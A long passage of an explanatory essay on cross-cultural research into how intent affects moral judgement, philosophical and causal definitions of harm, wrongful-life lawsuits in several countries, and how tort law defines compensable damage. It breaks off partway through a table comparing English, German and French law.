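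The result for food gives little support to the theory that people disregard intent when somebody violates purity. Participants in Los Angeles heard about a man who ate dog meat. Clark Barrett noted in his exchange with Dan Sperber on the Cognition and Culture site that they rated this as roughly neutral even when it was deliberate, so there was little for an innocent mistake to excuse. The Hadza objected to eating snake whether or not the man knew what it was, but they also gave intent little or no weight for theft and poisoning, so their answers don't show that purity is a special case.

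Barrett and colleagues also found that societies disagreed by far the most about the importance of intent in theft, and had almost no disagreement about its importance in food taboos. If cultures differed mainly over purity, food taboos should have produced the most disagreement. Together with the later experiments in which intent mattered as much for disgusting acts as for harmful ones, this makes the case for a separate psychology of purity fairly weak.

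### How far apart the societies were

Barrett and colleagues' statistical model also gives an estimate of how much the effect of intent varies between societies. On the model's logarithmic scale, the average effect is 1.62, which corresponds to the factor of 5. The standard deviation between societies is 0.51. If the effects follow a bell curve, 95 per cent of societies should lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the average:

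1.62 ± (1.96 × 0.51) = 0.62 to 2.62

Converted back into odds, this range is about 1.9 to 13.7. If a low-intent act had an even chance of a harsh rating, a high-intent act would have a 65 per cent chance in a society at the bottom of the range and a 93 per cent chance in one at the top.

The calculation treats the ten societies as a random sample of all societies, although the researchers chose them partly for their variety. It also assumes that people everywhere use the rating scale in the same way and that the estimated average and standard deviation are exact. Allowing for uncertainty in the average alone widens the range to roughly 1.4 to 19, and ten societies are too few to estimate the standard deviation precisely.

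The bell curve itself may be wrong. It implies that fewer than one society in a thousand would give intent no weight, but intent had no significant overall effect in two of the ten societies, Yasawa and the Himba. A sample too small to detect a real effect is a poor explanation for the Yasawa result, since 66 of the 322 participants came from there. When Curtin and colleagues re-analysed the data, the gap between high-intent and low-intent acts was only 0.08 standard deviations in Yasawa, compared with 1.80 in the Ukrainian village and 1.35 in Los Angeles.

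The Yasawan result may be partly due to how three ratings were combined into one score. Mercier (2016), in *Cultural variation in the mitigation of moral judgments*, points out that the Yasawans tended to rate more intentional acts as worse and more deserving of punishment, but expected the man's reputation to suffer more when the act was less intentional. Adding the ratings together would have partly cancelled out these tendencies. Mercier wonders whether Yasawans value competence more than goodwill, in which case someone who makes a mistake might lose more respect than a thief.

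### Excuses for hitting someone

In a second task, participants judged a man who strikes somebody on purpose but has a possible excuse.

| Why he struck | How people judged him |
|---|---|
| The other man was attacking him | Largely excused in every society tested; praised in Los Angeles and the Ukrainian village |
| He had to get to a bucket to put out a fire | Largely excused in every society tested; praised in the Ukrainian village |
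| He thought he was breaking up a fight, but the men were playing | Largely excused in some societies, not at all in others |
| He had a history of mental illness | Largely excused in some societies, not at all in others |
| He believed that hitting weak people toughens them up | Not excused anywhere |

The odds of a harsh rating were about 25 times higher for the other blows than for those struck in self-defence or out of necessity. Curtin and colleagues report that the Himba did not do this task, so it covered nine societies.

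The societies agreed quite closely on how to rank the excuses from worst to best. In the statistical model, differences between the excuses accounted for about four times as much variance as differences in how particular societies treated particular excuses. Because of this agreement, Barrett and colleagues accept a weak version of what they call the moral intent hypothesis, that a wrongdoer's reasons play some part in moral judgement in every society. They reject only the strong version, that people everywhere consider those reasons in most moral judgements.

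But the two excuses that worked everywhere, the fire and the attacker's knife, involved dangers a bystander could see, so people could accept them without considering what the man believed. A sincere mistake about a fight exists only in the man's mind, and the Yasawans did not accept it as an excuse at all. The results therefore fit better with universal agreement that circumstances can justify a blow than with universal agreement that innocent beliefs can excuse one.

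### Accidents and failed attempts in Fiji

Comparing accidents with deliberate harm shows whether intent matters, but not whether it matters more than the outcome. Testing that requires cases where intent and outcome conflict, so in *Weighing Outcome vs. Intent Across Societies*, McNamara, Willard and colleagues compared accidents with failed attempts to cause harm.

The participants were 151 indigenous Fijians on Yasawa, 219 Indo-Fijians and 561 people in the United States and Canada. The Indo-Fijians are descendants of labourers the British brought from India. Like the Yasawans, they have strong family ties and a sense of hierarchy, but they don't share the Yasawans' norm against speculating about what other people are thinking. Any difference between the two Fijian groups is therefore hard to attribute to collectivism in general.

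The table shows how much harsher or milder people were than they were towards accidents, in points on a scale from −2 to +2.

| Group | Failed attempt: badness | Failed attempt: punishment | Completed deliberate wrong: badness | Completed deliberate wrong: punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yasawans | 0.20 milder | 0.15 milder | 0.29 harsher | 0.39 harsher |
| Indo-Fijians | 0.85 harsher | 0.55 harsher | 1.36 harsher | 1.18 harsher |
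| North Americans | 0.50 harsher | 0.46 harsher | 0.66 harsher | 0.40 harsher |

Only the Yasawans thought accidents were worse than failed attempts. The difference was small and, for punishment, of borderline statistical significance. They still took intent into account, since they judged completed deliberate wrongs most harshly.

The last column shows that Yasawans and North Americans gave intent almost exactly the same weight when deciding on punishment, while Indo-Fijians gave it about three times as much. These figures use the usual measure, which compares accidents with deliberate acts. They don't fit the idea that Westerners are always at the extreme. McNamara and colleagues warn against comparing raw ratings across groups that may use the scale differently, but that warning applies equally to comparisons that make Westerners look unusual. The Indo-Fijians also rated the outcomes of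 the accidents as slightly positive, which could explain some of their leniency toward accidents.

The Yasawans were also less convinced that the accidents were accidents. They rated them near the middle of the scale from "on purpose" to "by accident", more than a point closer to "on purpose" than either of the other groups did, even though the stories had explained what the man knew and wanted. McNamara and colleagues suggest that Yasawans may suspect a hidden intention behind apparent mishaps, and mention local beliefs that sorcery can cause illness and death. If so, some of the Yasawans' harshness reflects a difference in how they applied the concept of intent, because they doubted that the harm was accidental rather than rejecting accident as an excuse.

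In a second experiment, the researchers tried to change how much people thought about minds. Before judging each story, 72 Yasawans and 132 Canadian students listed either thoughts or actions that God would want or not want from them. The Yasawans also did this for their ancestor spirits. After listing thoughts, Yasawans judged failed attempts 0.76 points worse and almost a point more deserving of punishment than after listing actions. Their judgements of accidents hardly changed. The Canadians showed no clear effect.

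McNamara and colleagues conclude that Yasawans can readily use intent but don't think of it as automatically as North Americans do. That is plausible, but the participants had just listed thoughts that God or the spirits would disapprove of, and had said whether such thoughts would bring punishment. Someone who has just recalled that wicked thoughts are sinful might well be harder on a man who had one and failed to carry it out. A reminder about ordinary thoughts, such as what a friend wants for dinner, would have been a better test.

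Being asked about God also seems to have affected answers in the first experiment. Some participants had been asked what God would think of the man in each story, as well as what they thought themselves. McNamara, Senanayake and colleagues (2021) separated their answers from the rest in *God's mind on morality*. Yasawans who had considered God's opinion judged accidents 0.40 points worse than failed attempts, while the other Yasawans judged the two alike. The 2019 paper had reported no significant effect of asking about God, but it had tested only whether the question shifted ratings overall, not whether it changed how people treated intent.

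The strongest claim about Yasawa, that outcome matters more than intent there, depends on whether the researchers also asked a question about God. The evidence better supports a more modest claim. With or without that question, North Americans judged failed attempts worse than accidents, and Yasawans did not.

The follow-up also found that people expect God to judge much as their neighbours do. North Americans and Indo-Fijians expected him to punish more when an act seemed more intentional. Yasawans expected him to punish more when the outcome was worse, and intention made no significant difference. Yet other indigenous Fijians, asked to list what the Christian God likes and dislikes, used words associated with a person's spirit or character in about a quarter of the items, compared with 2 per cent for the ancestor spirits. Apparently, people can describe God as caring about character and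 still expect him to punish according to outcomes.

### Kinship

Curtin and colleagues proposed kinship intensity as a more general explanation for the differences between the ten societies. The term refers to how far family ties determine whom people marry, where they live and whom they have to help. In a village where everyone is bound to everyone else, a man's obligations are a good guide to what he will do, and his neighbours can't easily replace him, so they gain little from working out his motives. People who choose their friends and business partners from among strangers have more reason to care what those strangers intend.

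To test this, an ethnographer from each site described local practices such as cousin marriage, polygamy, clans and shared land, and three people scored the descriptions for kinship intensity. For each standard deviation increase in the score, the gap between judgments of high-intent and low-intent acts was about 0.3 of a standard deviation smaller. The relationship was strongest for theft and not significant for food taboos. In the story about the blow, the gap was smaller in societies with intense kinship because people there judged low-intent acts more harshly than people elsewhere did, while judging deliberate violence about as harshly.

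The link between kinship intensity and how much intent matters is less certain than the statistics suggest. Curtin and colleagues analysed nearly 1,300 responses, but these came from only ten societies, each with a single value for kinship intensity. Their model allows some societies to be harsher than others on average, but it assumes that only kinship changes how much intent matters from one society to another. If anything else does too, the model could overstate the precision of the link. The researchers also stress that the sample is small and that a correlation doesn't establish a cause.

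Individual societies fit the pattern less well. The Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea have some of the most intense kinship in the sample, but their intent gap was 0.85 standard deviations, more than ten times that of Yasawa. The Himba have less intense kinship, and intent had no significant overall effect on their judgments. The Indo-Fijians weren't part of this analysis, but they rely heavily on their relatives and gave intent more weight than the North Americans did. Barrett and colleagues cite a study in which American Christians gave intentions more weight than American Jews did, probably more because of religious teaching than kinship.

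In the ethnographic archive, strict-liability rules were somewhat more common where kinship was more intense. But the archive has usable information on only 38 societies, so the true relationship could be positive or negative.

### Culture or context

Sperber's suggestion that the Yasawans simply pointed to the middle of the scale can't fully explain their answers, because they excused self-defence and necessity in the same study, and in the later one they rated accidents well below stories in which nobody did anything wrong.

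His objection that the theft is between strangers is harder to dismiss. He cites earlier research in which Yasawans found it more acceptable to steal from expensive tourist resorts than from people in their own village. Societies also differed most about intent when judging theft, and part of that difference could come from how much people care about theft from strangers.

Thom Scott-Phillips argued that the ratings show only that people answered the questions differently, not that their moral judgements differ. Barrett replied that ratings of badness, punishment and reputation moved together, as expected if people were making moral judgements. He pointed out that people may call a piece of tuna bad, but they don't want to punish it. This is a good reason to think that participants were judging morally, but it doesn't show that people in different places were judging the same act.

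Barrett and Saxe raise a different objection. They argue against ranking whole cultures by how much weight they give to mental states, because people everywhere consider mental states in some situations and not in others, and those situations are much the same across societies. Intent matters less, for example, when an act is inherently dangerous. In one American experiment, participants judged a truck driver who hit a cyclist after running over a nail he couldn't have foreseen. They held him more liable if the truck was carrying dangerous chemicals.

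Barrett and Saxe support their view with a comparison from the ten-society study. The differences in how societies judged particular offences accounted for about twice as much variance as the differences in how much weight societies gave to intent. They infer that context matters much more than culture. But the larger figure measures something else:

| What varies | Variance |
|---|---|
| How harshly a particular society judges a particular offence, whatever the intent | 0.64 |
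| How much intent matters in each society, averaged over offences | 0.26 |
| How much intent matters for each offence, averaged over societies | 0.25 |
| Any further difference in how much intent matters for a particular offence in a particular society | 0.23 |

The first figure rises if Hadza object to eating snake and Angelenos don't object to eating dog, even if neither group cares whether the man knew what he was eating. It therefore doesn't measure how people use intent. Only the other three figures do, and they are almost equal, though the comparison is rough because the last one comes from a separate model.

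A weaker form of Barrett and Saxe's claim still holds. Within a single society, the importance of intent varies from one offence to another with a variance of about 0.48 (0.25 + 0.23), nearly twice the variance between the societies' averages. But it varies by almost the same amount between societies for a single offence, with a variance of about 0.49 (0.26 + 0.23). On the same assumptions as before, intent would multiply the odds of a harsher rating by between 1.3 and 20, depending on the society.

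Culture and context therefore account for about the same amount of variation, and neither average is a good guide to a particular case. Knowing that Los Angeles gives intent a lot of weight, and that intent matters a lot for theft, still leaves almost a third of the variation unexplained. Barrett and Saxe are right that culture and context work in combination. But the data don't support explaining the variation by these combinations instead of by cultural differences, because the differences between the societies' averages are just as large.

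Kupfer and colleagues try to explain both kinds of variation with a single flexible system. They propose that people everywhere consider a wrongdoer's state of mind when the likely benefits, such as keeping a useful ally, outweigh the effort or social risk. How much weight people then give to what they find depends on the situation. Experiments on distraction fit this account, since people doing a second task can still tell that a harm was accidental but judge it more harshly. Loyalty has a similar effect. When strong partisans in the United States learned that a violation was accidental or had a good reason, they reduced their blame less for a political opponent than for someone on their own side.

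The theory also explains why people in societies with dense family networks sometimes examine motives closely. Before punishing a man accused of deserting a cattle raid, the Turkana of East Africa discuss whether he acted out of cowardice. His motive matters because other men may have to rely on him in the next raid.

This account is weak because it can explain almost any result after the fact. If people ignore intent, finding out about it must have taken too much effort or risk, and if they consider it, the benefit must have been worth the effort or risk. Kupfer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet directly tested one of their main predictions, that people interpret a relative's state of mind more charitably than a stranger's. The Fijian results would be another good test. Yasawans and Indo-Fijians live under the same government and both depend heavily on their families, yet they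 treat accidents very differently. To explain this difference, researchers would first need to measure what each group gains and risks by asking about motives, and only then look at its moral judgements.

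## What it is to harm someone

Experiments on the relative importance of intent and outcome rely on the assumption that participants can recognize a bad outcome. That assumption is reasonable when a man pours insecticide into villagers' drinking water and they fall ill. But if the insecticide also killed a parasite that would have made them even sicker, philosophers who share a language and training disagree about whether he harmed them.

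### Four accounts of harm

The most widely accepted account compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. As Hanna (2015) states it in *Harm*, an event is harmful overall for a person if and only if she is better off in the closest possible world where it doesn't occur, which is roughly how things would have gone without it. On this counterfactual comparative account, the man at the well did the villagers no overall harm, because without him the parasite would have made them sicker.

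Another account compares a person's condition after an act with their condition before it. The villagers were well in the morning and ill in the evening, so on this view the man harmed them. This is simple, but it goes wrong when the person's condition would have changed without the act. A drug that slows a fatal disease helps the patient, even though she will be worse off next year than she is now. Someone who destroys the only dose of a cure leaves the patient as ill as before, but most people would say he harmed her.

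Non-comparative accounts, developed by the philosophers Seana Shiffrin and Elizabeth Harman, use neither comparison. On Harman's version, anyone who causes another person pain, disease, disability or death harms her, however she would have fared otherwise. Shiffrin imagines a rich man who drops gold bars from a plane as gifts to the people below. One bar breaks a man's arm. He keeps the gold and may be better off overall, but Shiffrin thinks the donor harmed him. She thinks a rescuer who breaks a drowning woman's arm while pulling her out also harms her, though with excellent justification. These accounts have trouble with victims who don't end up badly off. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, point out that someone who steals half of a lottery jackpot arguably harms the winner, even though the winner is still rich.

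In *Harm to Others* (1984), the American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg asked which conduct the state may punish, and argued that harm, for this purpose, is a setback to a person's interests that also wrongs her. A shopkeeper who draws customers away from a rival by running a better shop doesn't harm her in this sense, because he sets back her interests without wronging her. A trespasser who crosses an empty field and damages nothing doesn't harm the owner either, because he wrongs the owner without setting back her interests. Feinberg's account fits the criminal law well, but it requires a theory of rights and doesn't settle what to measure a setback against.

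### Three hard cases

Suppose an assassin shoots a politician, and a second assassin would have shot him a moment later if the first had not. The politician would have died even without the first shot, so the counterfactual account implies that the shot didn't harm him. Philosophers call this the problem of pre-emption.

The counterfactual account can also imply harm where there seems to be none. Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so by this account Batman harmed him. Most people would say that Batman merely failed to benefit him.

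The third difficulty concerns people who would not otherwise exist. A woman takes a drug that will cause a disability in any child she conceives this month. If she had waited, a different egg and sperm would have produced a different child. The disabled child can't complain that she would have been healthier if her mother had waited, because she would never have been born. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

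| Account | Second assassin | Golf clubs | Child who would not otherwise exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual comparison | No harm | Harm | Harm only if never existing would have been better |
| Comparison with earlier state | Harm | No harm | No harm, because she had no earlier state |
| Non-comparative | Harm | No harm | Harm, if the disability is bad in itself |
| Setback that is also a wrong | Depends on how one measures the setback | No harm, unless Robin had a right to the clubs | In Feinberg's view, harm only if never existing would have been better |

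The non-comparative account does best on these cases but still fails with the lottery winner. Gardner (2014) rejects it but argues that harm can still explain what is wrong in the third case. She asks whether the child would be better off existing without the disability, rather than how the child would have fared if her mother had waited. The child would be better off, so the mother harmed her by conceiving her that month. This seems to imply that nearly all parents harm their children, since everyone falls ill at some point. That is easier to accept if parents, like the rescuer, can be fully justified in causing harm.

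### Whether to abandon the concept

In *Doing Away with Harm* (2012), the philosopher Ben Bradley argued that the concept of harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that moral theorists should replace it with better-behaved notions. He set out seven requirements for a good definition, including that it fit the clear cases, explain why harm matters and not rely on moral ideas. Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, finds five of the seven unobjectionable. Bradley thought the counterfactual account was the best available, but that pre-emption and failures to benefit were probably fatal to it.

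Some philosophers reply by defending the counterfactual account. Neil Feit argues that several events can harm someone together when none of them does so alone. The first assassin's shot and the second assassin's readiness to fire together leave the politician worse off. Feit's account identifies a harm, but it doesn't explain why we blame the man who fired. Others offer new definitions. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* holds that both the counterfactual account and the accounts on which harming means causing a bad state are probably false, and that other proposals have tended to do even worse.

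Alastair Norcross argued instead that a claim about harm is always relative to some alternative, which is usually clear from the conversation. A killer harmed his victim compared with leaving him alone, but not compared with torturing him before killing him. If Norcross is right, no act is harmful without qualification. *Some Acts Really Harm* argues that moral theorists can still rely on the standard account to call some acts harmful without naming an alternative.

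Bradley makes a strong case against a single short definition of "harm", but giving up the word wouldn't help much with the hard cases. A theorist who talks only about how well off people are would still have to decide whether to compare what happened to the politician with what would have happened if nobody had shot him or if the second assassin had. Judges and doctors also have to apply rules that contain the word.

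### Definitions with an adjustable baseline

Computer scientists have recently tried to define harm precisely enough for a machine to calculate. Richens and colleagues start from the counterfactual account, but let the user choose a default action as the baseline. For a known outcome, the harm is the average of

max(0, utility under the default action − actual utility)

over everything that might have happened under the default. Utility here is a number for how well things go for the person affected. The maximum ensures that someone who gains from the action counts as zero harm, so one person's gain can't cancel another person's loss.

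If the default is that Batman keeps the golf clubs, he does no harm by keeping them. If Robin had paid for the clubs in a shop, the default would be that he receives them, and a clerk who kept them would harm him. In cases of pre-emption, Richens and colleagues consider only the direct effect of the act, so they ignore the fact that the first assassin's shot also stopped the second assassin from firing.

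However, ignoring such indirect effects isn't always right. Suppose a thief steals one dollar from Bob, which prevents a more skilled thief from taking two. The first thief seems to have harmed him. Now suppose a woman shoots a prisoner to spare him death by torture. Her defenders would say she didn't harm him. Richens and colleagues show that the two cases have the same causal structure. They count only the direct effect of the theft but all the effects of the shooting. This gives plausible answers, but only because whoever applies the method has decided in advance which effects are relevant.

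Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of well-being instead of a default action. An event harms someone if two conditions hold:

- She ends up below the default level.
- The event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Their test of causation lets us hold some actual facts fixed. In the case of the assassins, we can hold fixed that the second one never fired and ask what would have happened without the first shot. The politician would have lived, so the first shot harmed him.

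Beckers and colleagues give an example in which the default differs between cultures. A customer thinks about tipping a waiter but keeps the money. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, it sounds natural to say that the customer harmed the waiter. It doesn't in European countries where nobody expects a tip, though the act, its effects and even the utilities can be identical.

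Judgments of harm also depend on which alternatives are considered. A self-driving car is eight seconds from hitting a stationary vehicle, and its driver, Bob, would need ten seconds to take over. The car steers into a safety fence, which injures him less than the collision would have. If the car could only hit the fence or the vehicle, Beckers and colleagues say it harmed Bob but not "strictly", because hitting the vehicle would have been worse. Bob insists that he could have swerved safely if the car had alerted him. If alerting him counts as an alternative and he is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him.

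Each team has found weaknesses in the other's definition. Beckers and colleagues imagine a doctor who prescribes the recommended drug to a patient who then has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If the default action is to follow the guidelines, the doctor took it, and so did no harm under Richens and colleagues' definition. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is a point of comparison, not a standard of good conduct, and that here we should compare the drug with no treatment.

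In one counterexample, Alice keeps her golf club instead of giving it to Bob, not knowing that a robber would have left Bob alone if Bob had been holding it. The robber harms Bob, so the default level against which harm is measured must be higher than Bob's level after the robbery. But with that default, Alice's decision also meets both conditions for harm, although she had no duty to give Bob anything. This objection seems strong because the same default has to apply to the robber and to Alice, and we expect different things of them.

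Both definitions handle the standard cases only if the user supplies a suitable baseline, and neither team offers a general method for choosing one. Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage, since reasonable people who disagree about whether euthanasia is harmful can at least see that they disagree about the baseline.

### Two treatments with the same survival rate

The choice of baseline can matter even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose 100 patients have a disease that 50 of them would survive without treatment. Treatment A saves 30 of the 50 who would otherwise die and kills nobody. Treatment B saves all 50 but kills 20 patients who would have survived untreated.

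- With A, 50 + 30 = 80 patients survive.
- With B, 50 + 50 − 20 = 80 patients survive.

Compared with no treatment, treatment A saves 30 people and kills none, while treatment B saves 50 and kills 20. Both leave 80 people alive, a net gain of 30, but only B does harm. Richens and colleagues use a similar example, in which the second treatment saves 40 and kills 10, also leaving 80 alive. They prove that the overall gain from any action is always its expected benefit minus its expected harm.

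A doctor who only counts survivors has no reason to prefer either treatment. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer treatments like A, and they propose subtracting an extra penalty for harm. If the doctor has only B, she has to decide how large the penalty should be. B saves 50 people and kills 20, so using it is better than doing nothing unless she thinks a death from the treatment is more than 50/20 = 2.5 times as bad as a death from the disease.

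The ranking depends on the baseline. The 20 patients who die under each treatment would all have lived under the other, so if the other treatment is the baseline, A and B do equal harm. Richens and colleagues note that a later measure by Beckers and colleagues, which compares each patient's outcome with the best available option, also finds harm in a treatment like A. They object that doctors normally call such a drug less effective for some patients, not harmful to them. Doctors do normally talk this way, but the family of someone who died under A might still call it harmful if B had been available.

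An ordinary clinical trial couldn't tell A from B. For both, it would show that 50 per cent of untreated patients and 80 per cent of treated patients survive, but nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. The 20 per cent who die under treatment might all have died without it, might all have lived, or might be a mixture. A and B are the two extremes. To know which treatment she has, the doctor needs to understand how it works, for example that it triggers a fatal allergy.

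This is a problem for AI systems that learn only from outcomes. Developers could penalise deaths after treatment B, but the penalty might be wrong if B's effects changed. Richens and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any objective that depends only on actions, circumstances and outcomes will favour a needlessly harmful action after some change in how actions produce outcomes. The theorem doesn't establish how common such changes are. Richens and colleagues also applied their measure of harm to a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole. Choosing a slightly lower dose than the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90 per cent and the average benefit by only 2 per cent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about how the same patient would respond to different doses, which the trial data can't confirm.

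### Children who sue over their own birth

Courts have decided cases that raise the non-identity problem. In 1976 a specialist in Fresno wrongly reported that a small girl called Hope Turpin had normal hearing, when she was completely deaf from a hereditary condition. Her parents then conceived Joy, who was also deaf. They said they would not have had another child if they had known about Hope's condition. Lawyers call a claim like Joy's "wrongful life" and the parents' own claim "wrongful birth".

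In *Turpin v. Sortini* (1982), the Supreme Court of California refused to compensate Joy Turpin for being deaf but allowed her to claim the cost of special teaching and hearing equipment. According to Laufer, this was the first time the highest court of an American state had allowed a wrongful-life claim. The judges reasoned that compensation should put the victim where she would have been without the negligence, but without it Joy would not have existed. They thought it impossible to decide rationally whether she was worse off than if she had never been born, but the costs of teaching and equipment were easy to measure.

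Two dissenting judges called it inconsistent to allow one kind of damages and refuse the other for the same wrong. The majority answered that courts should set a benefit against a loss only if both concern the same interest. Being born gave Joy the capacity for love and pleasure, which might outweigh her suffering, but it did not pay for her hearing equipment. This reply is coherent, but it means abandoning the question of whether Joy was worse off overall. The majority itself thought a jury would be very unlikely to find deafness worse than never existing.

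The English Court of Appeal had rejected such a claim entirely in *McKay* a few months earlier. Mary McKay was born disabled because her mother had caught rubella during pregnancy. Doctors had missed the infection. One of the court's reasons was that rubella, not the doctors, had caused the disabilities. But doctors seldom cause their patients' illnesses, and they are still liable if they carelessly fail to prevent or cure one. The court also feared that children would sue their mothers for not having an abortion, and thought it impossible to compare a disabled life with non-existence.

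France's highest civil court took the opposite view in 2000. Nicolas Perruche's mother had also had rubella, and had said she would end the pregnancy if she was infected. A laboratory and a doctor wrongly reassured her. The court held that Nicolas could claim compensation for the harm resulting from his disability. Disability groups protested that the ruling treated lives like his as not worth living, and doctors feared a wave of claims. In March 2002, parliament passed a law under which nobody can claim to have suffered harm merely by being born. The law also made the state responsible for the extra costs of care, so the French disagreement was partly about who should pay.

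In 2005, the Dutch Supreme Court went further than California. A midwife had failed to arrange prenatal tests despite a family history of chromosomal disorders, and Kelly Molenaar was born with severe disabilities. The court compensated Kelly for her suffering as well as her costs, and it also compensated her parents.

A year later, in *Harriton v Stephens* (2006), the High Court of Australia rejected the claim of Alexia Harriton, who was blind, deaf and intellectually disabled, and needed constant care. A doctor had failed to diagnose her mother's rubella. Justice Michael Kirby's dissent lists more than twenty American states that had rejected wrongful-life claims, and courts in Canada and Singapore that had followed *McKay*.

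English law now treats some of these children differently. In *Toombes v Mitchell* (2020), Evie Toombes, who was born with a spinal defect, sued the doctor who had failed to advise her mother to take folic acid before conceiving. The parties agreed, for the purpose of argument, that with proper advice her mother would have waited a few weeks and had a "genetically different" child. On the counterfactual account, Toombes is in the same position as Mary McKay, since neither would have existed if the doctors had done their job. But NHS Resolution's *Case of Note* explains that the judge ruled Toombes's claim lawful under a 1976 Act.

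The Law Commission, which drafted the Act, had distinguished carelessness that leads to a child's conception from carelessness that fails to prevent the birth of a child already conceived. It wanted courts to compensate some children in the first group by comparing their condition with what it would have been without the disability. Gardner proposes much the same comparison, and the Californian judges had rejected it as a fallacy. The Commission excluded the second group because it worried that doctors would feel forced to recommend abortions in doubtful cases. That worry is a reason not to compensate a child like Mary McKay, but it doesn't show that Evie Toombes was harmed and Mary McKay was not.

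German judges faced a related question about the end of life. A man with dementia who had left no instructions was tube-fed for more than five years, and his son claimed that the doctor had only prolonged his suffering. A Munich appeal court regarded the extra years as damage, as AAA Abrechnung aktuell's *BGH zur Lebensverlängerung* (2019) reports. The Federal Court of Justice (BGH) reversed this in *Kein Schadensersatz wegen unterlassenem Behandlungsabbruch bei krankheitsbedingtem Leiden* (2019), holding that no third party may judge the value of a human life, so even a life of suffering can't count as damage. The court's press release, which DocCheck's *Unnötige Lebensverlängerung* quotes, compares the man's continued life with the alternative, his death, so the judges understood the counterfactual comparison but thought they had no right to decide which was worse.

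### Culture or an unsettled concept

Culture probably explains part of this divergence. German judges have particular reasons to avoid ranking the value of lives, because the Nazis murdered disabled people. The countries also differ in their abortion laws and in how much the state pays for care, which affects how badly a disabled child needs to win in court. The agreement among common-law courts is weaker evidence of a shared concept than it looks, because the courts cited one another.

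But most of the disagreement also exists within single countries. The Californian judges split four to two. In Australia, one of the three judges who heard Alexia Harriton's first appeal would have allowed her claim. The Munich and federal judges applied the same German code to the same patient's case and reached opposite conclusions. French culture can hardly have changed much between the ruling of 2000 and the law of 2002. Judges on both sides used arguments that philosophers would recognise, and judges in different countries often used nearly the same words.

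The wrongful-life cases therefore suggest that people can disagree about what counts as harm even when they share a culture. They don't show how far cultures differ, since all these courts work in legal traditions that began in Europe. The tipping disagreement is different because an outsider who learns that American waiters live on tips can work out why Americans might think the customer harmed the waiter. No comparable fact about France would have shown her whether the judges or the parliament had the right idea of harm.

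## Which harms tort law compensates

Judges in the cases about children born disabled disagreed about whether the child was worse off at all. Most tort claims don't raise that problem. If a careless builder bursts a water main and the street has to close, a café owner who loses a week's customers has plainly lost money, but in much of Europe the builder owes her nothing.

Lawyers therefore separate harm in fact from damage that the law recognises. Banakas (2008), in *Unde Venis et Quo Vadis?*, describes two ways of connecting them. Under a "factual" concept of damage, any real harm, and only real harm, can count as damage. Under a "normative" concept, judges or legislators choose which harms count, and may even find damage where nobody seems worse off. Banakas thinks that English and French law mostly use a factual concept for careless injuries, and that German law is harder to classify.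 Every system has exceptions. An English landowner, for example, can sue even a harmless trespasser, because trespass is a wrong in itself.

### Three ways of defining damage

Article 1240 of the French Civil Code, which was Article 1382 until 2016, obliges anyone whose fault causes damage to another person to repair it. The code doesn't define damage. *Non-Economic Losses under Japanese Law from a Comparative Law Perspective* (Samudio, 2025) reports that French lawyers therefore require a loss to be certain, direct, personal and legitimate. A future loss can be certain if it is expected to happen, but not if it is merely possible. Whether a loss is legitimate depends on what society thinks worth protecting, which can change. French courts had often rejected claims from people whose unmarried partners had died in accidents, but in 1970 the Cour de cassation, the country's highest civil court,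 ruled that a claimant needs no legal relationship with the person who died (University of Texas School of Law, *Cour de Cassation*).

The German Civil Code (BGB) instead lists the interests it protects. Under § 823(1), a person who intentionally or negligently, and unlawfully, injures someone's life, body, health, freedom, property or "another right" must compensate the resulting damage. Money as such isn't on the list, so someone who loses only money must usually show that the defendant broke a law meant to protect people like him, under § 823(2), or deliberately harmed him in an immoral way, under § 826.

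German judges have added to the list by interpreting "another right". In 1954 they recognised a general right of personality, which protects interests such as a person's image, name and honour. Knetsch (2023) notes in *Should Wrongfulness be Required or is Fault Enough?* that this reversed a decision by the drafters of the code. In the 1890s, the "better circles of society" had thought it unacceptable to put such interests on the same level as property.

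In England, most claims for careless injury fall under the tort of negligence. The claimant must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage that was not too remote. Judges can use the duty requirement to exclude whole classes of loss. For example, a careless driver owes a duty to the man he runs over but not to the man's employer, who may lose money while the man is in hospital. The legal scholar Donal Nolan, whom Samudio discusses, defines damage in negligence as interference with a protected interest, typically someone's body, mind or property, and loss as being worse off.

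German and English courts have both allowed men to claim for the loss of their stored sperm, but on different legal grounds. In the German case, a hospital destroyed sperm that a patient had frozen before cancer treatment. As a translation in the German Law Archive shows, the court extended the protection of the body to cover the sperm, relying partly on the patient's right of personality. German law at the time allowed compensation for pain and suffering after bodily injury but not after property damage. In the English case, a Bristol hospital's freezer failed and ruined the sperm of six men. The Court of Appeal decided in 2009 that the men had suffered no bodily injury, but that the sperm was their property.

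### The cut cable

Spartan Steel made stainless steel in Birmingham. In June 1969, contractors digging up a road a quarter of a mile away cut the factory's electricity cable, and the power was off for 14 hours. The workers had to pour the half-melted metal out of the furnace before it set, which reduced its value by £368. The firm would have made £400 profit on that metal, and £1,767 on four more batches that it had no power to melt.

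The contractors admitted carelessness and disputed only the amount. In *Spartan Steel and Alloys Ltd. v Martin & Co (Contractors) Ltd* (1972, reported 1973), two of the three Court of Appeal judges allowed the £368 and the £400 but refused the £1,767. Lawyers call a loss like the £1,767 pure economic loss, because it doesn't follow from any injury to the claimant's own body or property.

German courts also distinguish property damage from purely financial loss. The BGH (1958) awarded nothing to a factory that lost nearly a day's production after an excavator cut its cable. The BGH (1976) also rejected a claim for 1,157 marks over a 27-minute power cut. But in 1964 the court had compensated a poultry farmer whose eggs spoiled when his incubators lost power, because the eggs were his property.

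A French court would probably compensate Spartan Steel for all its losses. In *The case studies*, Bussani and Palmer (2003) asked lawyers across Europe about a similar case, and the French answer was that the factory could recover for both its damaged machinery and two days of lost production.

| Spartan Steel's loss | England | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoiled metal, £368 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
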